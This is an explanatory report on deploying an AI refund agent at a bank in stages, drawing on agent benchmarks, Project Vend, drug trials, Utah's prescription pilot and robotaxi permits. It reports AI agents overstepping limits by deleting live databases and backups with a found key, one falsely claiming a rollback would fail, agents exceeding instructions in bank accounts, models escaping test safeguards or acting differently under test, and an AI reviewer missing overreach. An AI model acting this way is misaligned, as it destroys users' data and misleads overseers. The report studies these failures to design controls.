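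The bank can instead apply the threshold to the total paid to each customer over 30 days. The first $160 payment would then go through, but the second would bring the total to $320 and go to a clerk, who would see both claims. The 30-day window should roll forward daily, because a total that resets each calendar month would let someone collect $200 on 31 January and another $200 on 1 February.

A patient fraudster could still take $190 every 31 days, or about $2,200 a year, so the bank also needs a limit over a longer period, perhaps $600 a year. It should keep separate totals for each purchase and each receiving card, since one person may use several accounts. With these limits, more customers who are honest but shop often will have to wait for a clerk.

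Harm can also build up from steps that each look harmless, such as sending the invoice file to the auditor. Hossain and colleagues built an automatic monitor that tracks where each file came from and what the agent has done so far. It detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. Without its running record of those steps, it detected 16.

### Two approvers, audits, planted errors and a second model

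The FSB's suggestion of two approvers for large payments should help most when the two make different mistakes. If each clerk independently misses half of the errors, together they miss a quarter. But if the second clerk approves 80% of the errors that the first approved, they miss 40%. The second clerk should decide without seeing the first decision, and preferably use different evidence, such as the shop's records. Even if the clerks err independently, the second review catches only half of the errors the first missed, so it pays for itself only if the chance of error times the amount exceeds $10.

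Random audits can't stop a payment that has already been made, but they cover the small refunds and the refusals that a value threshold leaves out. If the agent's error rate jumped to 5%, clerks re-examining 200 random decisions a day could expect to find about ten errors, enough to trigger a kill criterion the same day.

The bank can measure how well its reviewers work by planting refunds it knows are wrong, much as Anthropic's researchers planted a dangerous command. If each of the seven clerks received one planted refund a day, the bank would have 140 results after 20 working days, enough to measure a catch rate of 50% to within about eight percentage points. It could then use the measured rate in the formula instead of a guess. Planted errors would also make bad requests about ten times as common, which might keep clerks more alert. The payment system must block planted refunds even if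 a clerk approves them, and they should resemble real mistakes, or clerks will learn to recognise the tests.

A second AI model can review every action. Anthropic reports that its automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, and that its performance did not decline in long sessions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases of an agent overstepping and blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic advises against using the reviewer to replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

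If those rates held for refunds, a second model would flag about 97 of the 20,000 requests a day, and 17 of those would be actual mistakes. One clerk could review all 97 and, by catching half of the mistakes among them, stop about eight of the day's 20. Having 208 clerks review every request at the same catch rate would stop ten. However, the rates come from coding, and a reviewer built on the same model as the agent may share its misunderstandings. The clerk could also still approve flagged mistakes. In Yan's experiment, an AI model referred all seven overreaching actions to a second group of people, who approved 46% of them.

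### Accountability and scale

The case for human approval is strongest for rare, very costly actions. For a $5 million transfer, a $2.50 review that catches half the errors pays for itself if the chance of error is more than one in a million. No canary release of practical length could show that an agent errs less often than that. Reviewers can also notice new problems. If the agent misread every request one day, clerks who see only the refunds above $200 would still see hundreds of wrong ones and could raise the alarm within minutes.

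Approval also identifies a person who can explain the decision to the customer or a court. The law sometimes requires human involvement. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions made by a machine alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. This rule probably doesn't cover a $60 refund, but it might cover closing a customer's account. A clerk who routinely approves whatever the agent proposes may not count as human involvement.

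However, approving all 20,000 refunds takes as many clerks as settling them without an agent. As the agent improves, mistakes become rarer and reviewers have less reason to look closely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing an agent also wears down the abilities that oversight requires. Clerks who only approve refunds may forget how to investigate one. The FSB accepted in its June draft that reviewing every agent decision does not scale, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, and Breeden has called approving every action unrealistic.

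These arguments mostly concern different actions, since a bank can examine five refunds above $500 very carefully even if it cannot examine 20,000. Clerks can maintain their skills by continuing to settle a random share of claims from scratch, without seeing the agent's answer. It is harder to preserve accountability by adding approvals. If planted errors show that clerks catch 14% of wrong refunds, a manager who keeps their approval as the main safeguard is more responsible for the next wrong refund than the clerk who approved it.

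## AI agents in business tests and in incidents

The refund agent's error rates of 0.1% and 5% are invented. Researchers have measured how real agents perform at trading, customer service and shopkeeping, mostly in simulations or with very little money at stake. Some agents with real permissions have destroyed data that businesses depended on.

### Trading agents without outside limits

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examines 15 published designs for trading agents built on language models. Two experts used a checklist to give each design full, partial or no credit on nine measures. Four measures cover whether the agent can foresee a sudden market crash, react quickly, limit its losses and recover afterwards. The other five cover attacks, such as false news, instructions planted in the agent's inputs, and cases where an attacker already controls the agent.

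No design earned full credit for handling market trouble, and 39 of the 60 ratings on those four measures were "no credit". None of the papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the model. Individual ratings are uncertain, since an AI model that made the same assessment disagreed with the experts on 53% of them. The code is firmer evidence, and none of the seven programs that teams had published enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. The QuantAgent paper describes a risk agent and an automatic loss limit that the released code does not contain. A bank that buys an agent should check that the controls in the supplier's documents exist in the product.

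These designs are research prototypes, and none of the released programs can send an order to a broker. If a firm connected one to a brokerage account, the broker's checks under the US market access rule would still apply, but an order to sell a client's 300 shares because of a false rumour would probably pass them all.

TradingAgents, the most widely used of the designs, is also slow. Several agents play analysts, researchers and risk managers and debate each trade, and even in the fastest setting a typical decision took more than four minutes. Knight's router would have lost about $40 million in that time. Wang and Saxena propose separating this slow reasoning from a "fast path" of fixed rules. When the price jumps, these rules freeze new orders and cancel pending ones without calling the model.

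To estimate the effect of the missing controls, Wang and Saxena gave three language models 300 shares each in a company and an unsourced report that regulators were investigating it. DeepSeek's and Google's models sold every time and OpenAI's sold in 77% of cases, nearly always the whole holding. They then put up to 800 agents that traded this way into a simulated market. In the table, hard limits cap each agent's holding and stop it from trading after a 3% loss, and the news check requires a second source.

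| 400 agents following DeepSeek's decisions | Average deepest fall after a false headline | Average deepest fall in a crash that starts elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| News check only | 0.1% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits only | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Fast path only | 1.1% | 9.2% |

The trading pause that American exchanges apply to large companies' shares did not trigger in any of 300 runs with the false headline. The pause depends on how far the price is from its average over the previous five minutes, and the agents' orders arrived gradually enough that the average fell too. With faster reasoning, the agents decided every minute instead of every four, so they sold into the outside crash sooner and deepened it to 35.9%.

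A loss limit that barred losing agents from trading helped, but one that sold their shares at a 3% loss turned 400 of 450 simulated shocks into falls of more than half. The Chicago exchange's five-second pause was designed to prevent this chain reaction. When many agents hold the same shares, a stop should therefore halt their trading without selling their shares.

The size of these crashes depends on the simulation's assumptions. All the agents hold the same share, and in the main version they all decide once every four minutes. When Wang and Saxena let each agent's interval vary between one and ten minutes, the proportion of 400-agent runs in which the headline caused a crash fell from 100% to 13%. The evidence that the controls help is stronger, because in all 15 versions the fast path and hard limits together kept the deepest fall within about one percentage point of its level without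 agents. But the controls also caused false alarms. In a calm hour, the fast path halted agents based on Google's model 2.4 times on average.

The study also gives a reason not to test agents on famous cases, which a model may remember. In 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. Given the original tweet, Google's model sold in 28% of decisions, and most of its other replies identified the hoax. When the text said "the President" instead of Obama's name, the model sold in 96%. A bank that tests its refund agent on well-known frauds could have the same problem. Some recent models also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a good offline result can justify starting the next early stage but not loosening that stage's limits.

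### Succeeding every time

A refund agent has to handle the same kind of request correctly many times. Tau-bench, a 2024 benchmark, measures this on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent talks to a simulated customer and must follow a company's written policy while using tools that change the company's records. It succeeds if the records end up in the right state, according to *Τ bench* on systems-analysis.ru.

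The test's measure of repeated reliability, pass^k, is the probability that the agent succeeds in every one of k independent attempts at the same task. Testers can estimate it as

pass^k = average over all tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where n is the number of attempts at a task, c is the number of successes, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose an agent tries a task eight times and succeeds six times. There are 56 ways to choose three of the eight attempts, and 20 of them contain only successes. For that task pass^3 is 36%, although the agent succeeds 75% of the time.

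Software testers often use a different measure, pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts works. That suits a programmer who can run an agent three times and keep the best result, but not a bank issuing refunds, because each attempt could send a real payment.

In the original paper, which Future AGI quotes, leading 2024 agents such as GPT-4o succeeded in fewer than half of the tasks, and pass^8 in the shop was below 25%. Models have since improved a great deal, but one success still overstates an agent's reliability. CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard*, from a similar test for in-car assistants, gives both measures for models from 2025 and early 2026. The last column is the cube of the single-attempt score.

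| Model | One attempt | All three attempts | All three, if every task were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% | 58% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 54% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2 | 68% | 53% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51% | 38% | 13% |

The models did much better on three attempts than the last column predicts, so they must have failed many of the same tasks each time. Consistent failures are easier for a bank to handle, because it can find them in the offline test and send those types of request to clerks. The gap between the first two scores comes from tasks that a model only sometimes gets right, and testing each task once would wrongly clear some of them. GPT-5.2 had the best score on one attempt but was less consistent than two of its rivals, so a bank that chose by that score, as is usual, could pick a less dependable model. Ambiguous requests also lowered scores. Claude Opus 4.6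 succeeded on all three attempts for 80% of the basic tasks but only 46% of those with an ambiguous request.

Newer models would presumably score higher. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* reports a best accuracy of 80.0%, as of 20 November 2026, on the airline part of tau-bench's 2025 successor. This is not a pass^k score. It probably understates what the best agents can do, because OpenRouter runs the test to compare the companies that host models. A third version, from March 2026, added banking tasks. Even so, 165 tasks are too few to distinguish a 1% error rate from 0.1%, a difference of 180 wrong refunds a day at full volume.

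The tests themselves have had problems. *τ-bench (airline, clean)* explains that some of the airline test's original answers cancelled flights that the policy forbade cancelling, so an agent that obeyed the policy lost marks. The leaderboard *TAU-bench Airline* removed one agent's results in December 2025 because the agent's instructions included examples from the test. A bank that tests an agent on old refunds could have both problems, because the clerk's recorded decision may be wrong and the developers may have used the same cases to write the agent's instructions.

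Checking only the final records misses some harm, such as an unauthorised promise in a letter to the customer. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends that firms also examine rule violations and the record of each step before they release an agent.

### Agents that ran a shop

In 2025, Anthropic's *Project Vend* tested an agent over about a month instead of on separate tasks. Anthropic and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI safety, put the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers, who were mostly Anthropic's staff. It lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent.

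A second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), used newer models and better tools. The agent could now see what each item had cost and collect payment before ordering. It still had no way to pay suppliers, so a person checked every purchase. Weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to a simple procedure requiring the agent to research prices and delivery times before quoting them.

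Anthropic altered the models, tools and instructions along the way and had no control group, so it is hard to say how much each change helped. Staff also grew tired of pressing the agent for discounts, which probably improved the shop's results by itself. After Anthropic brought in Wall Street Journal reporters as fresh testers, the agent lost more than $1,000 at the newspaper. A bank that relies on its own employees to attack its agent could mistake their waning effort for an improvement in the agent.

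Anthropic also gave the shopkeeping agent a manager, a second agent that had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the shop an item's full price instead of part of it. The manager refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many weaknesses. This supports the worry that a second model will repeat the first one's misunderstandings, although the evidence comes from only one small shop. The rise in refunds and credits as discounts fell also suggests that a bank should count goodwill credits and waived fees towards the same limit as refunds.

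At one point both agents were ready to sign a contract that fixed the price of onions for delivery in January. A 1958 American law bans onion futures, and the deal stopped only because another employee knew this. A list of the kinds of agreement the agent was allowed to make would have blocked the contract, which covered about $260 of onions and was too small for any reasonable limit on value to catch.

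### Agents that deleted live data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the live system. He learned of the deletion from the agent's own messages, but Fortune does not say how soon.

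Lemkin had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, but the freeze existed only in those instructions. The agent had permission to change the live data, and the preview and live versions of his application shared a database, according to SaaStr. He found no way to enforce a freeze on the platform, and the agent broke it again seconds after he complained in public, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

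The agent also wrongly reported that a rollback would not work. Lemkin recovered the data himself, but someone who believed the agent might have given up. Replit then began automatically separating test databases from live ones, which would have prevented the loss. The Stack (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive also pointed to backups that restore a whole project with one click.

A more damaging case followed on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. A coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6 in the programming tool Cursor, was working in a test environment when a login failed. It searched for another way to log in and found a digital key in an unrelated file. PocketOS's founder, Crane, explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that he had created the key to manage web addresses and had not realised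 it also gave full control of the company's account at Railway, its cloud provider. The agent used the key to delete the live database and its backups in nine seconds.

Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms to collect cars, but the firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the rest of the data. Railway had recovered it by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

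Railway's Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company already gave anyone who deleted a database through its website 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a command sent directly by software took effect at once. Railway now applies the delay to both. Crane noticed the deletion within minutes, so the delay would have prevented the loss even with the same agent, key and command.

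Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's keys could be restricted. Crane writes that they could not, while Abdelwahab writes that narrower keys existed but that the setup process did not make the choice obvious. Most of the types Abdelwahab lists restrict where a key works more than what it can do, so both accounts may be partly right. A key that worked only in the test environment would have protected the live data.

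Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the database, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. This list, which he calls a confession, is weak evidence of the cause because a language model can produce a plausible explanation after any event. In the Replit incident, the agent's statement about rollback was false.

AI Productivity's *Claude Code Nuked a Developer's Production Database and 2.5 Years of Records* reports that Claude Code deleted another developer's live database, which held two and a half years of records. As at PocketOS, the agent could also delete the backups. A bank that uses an agent to handle refunds should keep its payment logs where the agent cannot change them.

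In October 2026, American banks detected customers' personal AI agents inside their accounts, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026). EconoTimes' *Axios Reports AI Agents Reached U.S. Bank Accounts, Sometimes Beyond Instructions* (2026) reported that customers had generally supplied their own login details, but that some agents appeared to go beyond their instructions. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* reported that some agents attempted transactions that breached policy.

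An agent using a customer's login can do almost anything the customer can. If a payment it makes looks like the customer's own, the bank may not notice a mistake until the customer complains, when it may be too late to recall the money. A separate login that let agents only view the account, or pay up to a small limit, would cap the loss.

Experimental OpenAI models escaped testing safeguards in 2026 and gained access to systems at the AI company Hugging Face and elsewhere, Reuters reported in *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026). Reuters also reported that this led several American banks to restrict their own agents.

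### Known totals and real losses

Tests are artificial, and incidents don't show how often agents fail. Wang and Saxena can calculate how often each model sold, because each made 324 decisions in their main experiment, but the shares were imaginary and no fraudster had spent weeks looking for wording that worked. At PocketOS the damage was real, but nobody knows how many other agents worked near live databases that week without deleting anything. If coding agents complete 10 million tasks a month, the public record is consistent with a rate of one deletion in 10 million tasks, but also with about one in 10,000, since 1,000 other firms could have had the same accident that month and told nobody.

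Public cases are also a skewed sample. Lemkin and Crane run small companies and told their stories on social media, but a bank has good reasons to keep an accident quiet, so the lack of a well-known refund disaster is only slightly reassuring. Early reports can overstate the harm. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident register, lists significant data loss, but Railway later restored the data.

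People who describe an accident may also have a stake in it. Crane had contacted lawyers, and Railway uses its account to promote its own connection for agents, which it claims makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue because the list of tools is fixed. A short list limits what an agent can do, but the agent can still misuse a tool on the list.

A bank could turn an incident like the PocketOS accident into a test by copying its systems, leaving a powerful key in an unrelated file, and giving the agent 300 tasks in which its normal login fails. If the agent uses the key in six of them, the bank can estimate the rate at 2%, which it could not do from the accident itself. Even if the agent never uses the key, the true rate could be as high as 1%, so the bank should still remove such keys from its live systems.

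The canary release comes closest to combining a known number of requests with real consequences, because the bank knows how many requests the agent has handled and real customers sent them. If the pre-action checks block three forbidden payments in 5,000 requests, the bank has a failure rate from real work without losing any money. Blocked payments never appear in an incident register, so the bank has to record them itself, along with the number of requests.

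## Staged permission in medicine and driverless vehicles

A bank mostly decides for itself how quickly to expand the release of its refund agent, while drug companies and driverless car makers need outside permission for at least some steps. Both fields also have experience with stopping. An independent board ended one drug trial early, and one robotaxi company lost its permits three weeks after a single collision.

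### Drug trials and monitoring boards

A new drug usually goes through three phases of trials before a company can sell it. In phase 1, researchers give increasing doses to between 20 and 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to learn what dose people tolerate. Phase 2 tests the drug on up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in roughly 300 to 3,000 randomly assigned patients. If none of 3,000 patients on a drug has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be one in 1,000, the same bound the bank got from 3,000 clean refunds. Companies therefore keep collecting reports of side effects after the drug goes on sale.

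In many large trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug, so the people running the trial can't see harm building up in one group. An independent monitoring board, made up mostly of doctors and statisticians with no stake in the drug, reviews each group's results at planned intervals. The trial's rules set in advance what difference between the groups should prompt a stop, and usually require stronger evidence at early reviews to limit false alarms. The board treats these thresholds as guides because it also has to weigh side effects and news from other trials. It then advises the trial's sponsor, who decides whether to stop the trial.

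The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows the need to monitor the outcome that matters. In the 1980s doctors gave flecainide and encainide to people with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. Irregular beats predict sudden death and the drugs suppressed them, so many doctors assumed the drugs saved lives. The trial enrolled only patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed. The researchers stopped both drugs in April 1989 on the advice of the trial's monitoring board. In the final count, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. A bank could make a similar mistake if it judged its AI agent by how fast the agent cleared the queue.

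### TGN1412 and the first person dosed

On 13 March 2006, researchers at a trial unit in Northwick Park Hospital in London gave six healthy men TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system, and gave two others a placebo. Nobody had taken the drug before. Relative to body weight, the dose was one five-hundredth of a dose that had not harmed monkeys.

The researchers started the infusions about ten minutes apart, but the symptoms took about an hour to appear, so all six men had received the drug before staff understood the danger. All six suffered organ failure and needed intensive care. They survived, though one lost his toes and parts of his fingers. Britain's medicines regulator found no error in how the unit prepared or gave the doses, and concluded that the drug had probably acted on people in a way the animal tests had not predicted.

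An expert group set up by the British government recommended giving a new high-risk drug to one person first and waiting before dosing the next. European guidance adopted the practice, now called sentinel dosing. A gap of a few hours between the first and second doses that morning would probably have spared five of the six volunteers.

The gap between steps has to be longer than the harm takes to appear. A bank that switches every request to a new version of its agent at 9:00 will have settled about 208 by 9:15, when the first payments leave the queue. It could instead let the new version settle one request, check that exactly one payment arrived, then try ten, and start the canary the next day. This takes almost no effort and would catch double payments, but not fraud that takes weeks to surface, because no bank will wait weeks between refunds.

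Sentinel dosing also fails if nobody acts on the first bad result. In January 2016, a volunteer taking daily doses of the experimental drug BIA 10-2474 in Rennes, France, went to hospital on the evening of the fifth day. The next morning, the trial's staff gave the other five volunteers in his group another dose. The hospitalised man died, and four of the others developed neurological symptoms. French inspectors criticised the decision to continue. It is safer to stop dosing by default after a serious event and resume only once someone has explained it.

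### Approving updates in advance

Medical devices that use AI pose a problem for regulators because their models can change after approval. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates American drugs and medical devices, must normally review a significant change to a device before the company can release it. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device, and the company can then make the planned changes without applying again.

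According to the FDA's guidance, a plan has three parts. The first describes the specific changes. The second sets out how the company will collect data and retrain, test and release the model, including the results the model must achieve. The third assesses the changes' risks and benefits. Suppose a program flags possible strokes on brain scans, and its maker wants to retrain it for a new type of scanner. The plan might require the new version to detect at least 92% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans, with no decline for any age group. If it detects 91%, the maker can't release it under the plan. Using the program to look for tumours would need a new application, because that would change its purpose.

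With a change control plan, a regulator commits in advance to letting a firm proceed, whereas a firm that sets a kill criterion commits in advance to stopping. A bank could use the same plan format internally. New wording for letters could go straight to a small canary release if it passed a specified test, while a new payment tool would always need a fresh decision. But the plan covers only changes that the maker foresees and controls, which excludes a supplier's unannounced updates.

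### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is testing staged permission with the health company Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The state signed an agreement with the company in October 2025. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state promised not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to the contract. The pilot covers about 190 drugs.

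A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The AI checks a national record of dispensed prescriptions, asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent illness, and then recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It cannot start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances.

Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases for AI prescription renewals. In phase 1, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase 2, the AI sends renewals directly to the pharmacy and doctors review every one afterwards. In phase 3, doctors review a monthly sample of 5% to 10%.

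Phase 1 was originally to end after 250 patients, whatever drugs they took. The state has since tightened this rule. Each group of drugs now moves to phase 2 separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the approval of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Under the original rule, if only ten of the first 250 renewals had been for blood thinners and all ten had been error-free, the error rate for those drugs could still have been as high as 26%. With 250 error-free renewals in the group, the upper bound is 1.2%, which is still high for a drug that can cause serious bleeding.

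The agreement lists the measures for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but gives no pass marks. The state's newer pilots, in which AI systems also choose treatments, have firmer rules. To leave the first stage, a system needs at least 95% agreement with doctors and must not have missed any case it should have refused to handle. The newer pilots also have a proper kill criterion. A severe adverse event must be reported to the state within 24 hours, and it pauses the AI's independent decisions and restores full review by doctors.

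One of these pilots, for acne, began in September 2026. Doctors approve prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and review those for the next 500 afterwards, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Law professor Sara Gerke told the publication that a state can waive its own laws but not federal ones, which leaves open whether such a system is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission.

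#### Results so far

Doctronic was still in phase 1 seven months after launch. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Cases in which the AI recommended renewal | 72% |
| Those recommendations that the first doctor agreed with | 91% |
| Those that the first or second doctor found appropriate | 97% |
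| Cases the AI did not renew that doctors thought "overly cautious" | 31% |

The 97% is less impressive than it looks because a second opinion could raise the figure but never lower it. A second doctor examined a case only if the first had asked for more information. If second doctors had also reviewed the renewals that the first doctors approved, they would probably have questioned some. The 91% would fall short of the 95% that the state requires in its newer pilots, although the tasks differ.

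State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide presentation for the state's medical board, makes a fairer comparison, reporting that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other. Agreement may still overstate how good the AI is, because the doctors worked for Doctronic and automation bias could have led them to accept the AI's suggestions. The state has started an independent evaluation.

After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic's own analyses, which used a published risk scale, rated no disagreement between the AI and a doctor above minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers did find weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit. Because doctors had checked every renewal, this record can't show how safe the AI would be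 without them.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That may help patients who would otherwise run out of medicine, but tuning creates a new version of the system, so the count of 250 should start again, at least for the drugs the tuning affects.

#### The dispute with the medical board

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot, which they had learned about late. The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Division of Professional Licensing argued that the pilot was already safe because a doctor reviewed every renewal, and described the board's role as advisory. The AI office kept "absolute authority to modify or cancel the pilot". In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*,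 Perrone (2026) reported that a board of five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversaw the programme.

The state's argument was reasonable for phase 1, but the board's main concern was what would happen once the reviews ended. Its members' expertise also proved useful. Clinical experts who reviewed Doctronic's list before launch had removed several drugs but left flecainide, which the 1989 trial had shown to be dangerous after heart attacks. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards then raised concerns publicly, and in May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing flecainide and adding checks for blood thinners. The state has since taken flecainide off the list and set up a working group with the medical board.

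The dispensing record shows which drugs a patient collected, but not the blood test results that might reveal a drug has become unsafe. In its memorandum, the office still advised against requiring full medical records, partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and might lose access to the service. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or talk to a doctor. This seems defensible while doctors review every renewal, but less so afterwards, since a review of the same incomplete information may miss the same problem.

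### California's permits and Cruise

California permits driverless cars in similar stages. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and a third for opening the cars to the public. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may charge passengers.

In August 2023 the commission let Cruise, controlled by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and Cruise halved its fleet at the DMV's request.

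On the evening of 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet underneath. She was seriously injured.

Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, the staff showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and the department learned about the dragging from another government agency. Lawyers hired by Cruise to investigate concluded that staff had meant to play the whole video, that a poor internet connection may have interrupted it, and that nobody described the dragging aloud. On 24 October the DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits because it considered the cars unsafe and the company's account misleading.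 Cruise could still test with safety drivers, so the DMV had in effect returned Cruise to the first stage.

Two days later Cruise stopped driverless service across the country, and in November it recalled 950 cars to correct the software. It estimated that without the correction, a similar accident with a serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver, so at those rates the chance of such an accident over that distance was between 5% and 39%. Cruise could therefore have completed every stage of permission honestly without encountering the fault.

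Cruise's incomplete reporting probably damaged the company as much as the fault did. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator for incomplete crash reports, and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false one. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service that December, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

### Waymo's recalls and the new rules

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It has also had several recalls, which for software usually means an update:

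| Recall | Fault | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Two cars hit the same pickup truck, which was under tow at an odd angle | 444 |
| June 2024 | A car hit a telephone pole | 672 |
| May 2025 | Cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers | 1,212 |
| December 2025 | Cars passed stopped school buses | About 3,000 |

In the pickup truck case, the second Waymo car, running the same software, hit the truck minutes after the first. The school bus recall shows that a correction needs its own test. Austin's school district, whose buses carry cameras, reported that violations continued after Waymo updated its software. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo declined, and the district had no power to make it stop.

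Waymo's overall record is strong. By its own analysis, its cars had 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same 127 million miles, up to September 2025. The figures cover real roads and a known distance, but Waymo chose the comparison, and its cars may not drive the same streets at the same times as other people. Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion. Even if there had been none in 127 million miles, the true rate could still be as high as 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, about twice the American average.

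Rules that California's DMV proposed in April 2025 would require at least 50,000 test miles at each testing stage for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. They would also let the DMV restrict a fleet's size, speed or area instead of suspending the whole permit. The mileage requirement for cars is low, since 50,000 miles without a crash would be compatible with an average of one crash every 17,000 miles, while American drivers have a police-recorded crash about once every 500,000 miles. The milder sanctions seem more valuable than the mileage minimum, because a regulator that can only suspend permits may hesitate to do so.

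Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Texas, which used to let companies operate without a state permit, now requires one that officials can suspend. The federal regulator, by contrast, loosened its reporting rule in June 2025, giving companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes.

### Who should be able to stop a payment agent

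These cases divide the power to stop in different ways:

| Case | Who could stop it | Where that body got its information |
|---|---|---|
| Heart drug trial | The sponsor, on an independent board's advice | The board saw each group's results directly |
| Doctronic | The state's AI office or the company | Mostly the company's reports and its doctors |
| Cruise | The DMV or the company | The company, then another agency |
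| Waymo and school buses | The company or a regulator | The school district's cameras, among others |

A bank knows its agent best and can stop it fastest, but its managers want the project to succeed. A state regulator has no stake in the project's success, but the DMV took three weeks to suspend Cruise. In that time, the refund agent would settle about 420,000 requests at full service. An independent board inside the bank is a reasonable compromise. It might have three members from outside the project, including at least one who has handled refunds, since Utah's experience suggests that technical specialists can overlook what practitioners notice. The board should read the payment system's records directly instead of the project team's summaries. A monitoring board in medicine only advises, but a bank should probably let its board stop the agent immediately and require a senior manager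 to give written reasons for overruling it.

Medicine's approach to consent is harder for a bank to copy. People in drug trials agree to take part, and Doctronic's patients can ask for a human doctor at any point. If a bank let customers opt out of its canary, those who stayed might have simpler claims, which would make the comparison with the clerks less reliable. Utah's officials acknowledge a similar problem with the patients who choose Doctronic. The bank could instead keep its sample random by letting any customer ask a clerk to reconsider the agent's decision afterwards.

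A bank can repay a wrongly refused $60, but nobody can reverse an organ failure, so a payment agent can reasonably move through the stages faster than a drug if its limits are low. However, a fraudster may well study the trial and wait for full service, which a disease can't do. A payment agent's clean record therefore goes out of date sooner than a drug's, and the bank should keep its monitoring board after the last stage.

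## What financial regulators ask and what firms do

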